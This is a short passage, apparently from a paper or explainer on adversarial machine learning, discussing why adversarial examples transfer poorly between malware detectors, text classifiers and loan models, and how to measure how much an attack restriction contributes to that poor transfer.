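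The attacker's goal is unlikely to be what prevents transfer between most malware and intrusion detectors, because the attacker needs only one label, "benign". Mismatched representations are a more plausible cause of poor transfer between copies of MalConv, which may represent byte values differently, and between text classifiers that split words differently. This explanation is weaker for two loan models trained on the same columns, because a change to the loan amount changes the same input in both.

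Measuring how much a restriction contributes to poor transfer requires comparing the restricted attack with an unrestricted one that has the same goal and search method. Suppose 3% of the restricted examples that fool one malware detector also fool another. If 4% transfer when the attacker can change any byte, the restriction accounts for only one percentage point of the failures, but if 60% transfer, it accounts for most of them.
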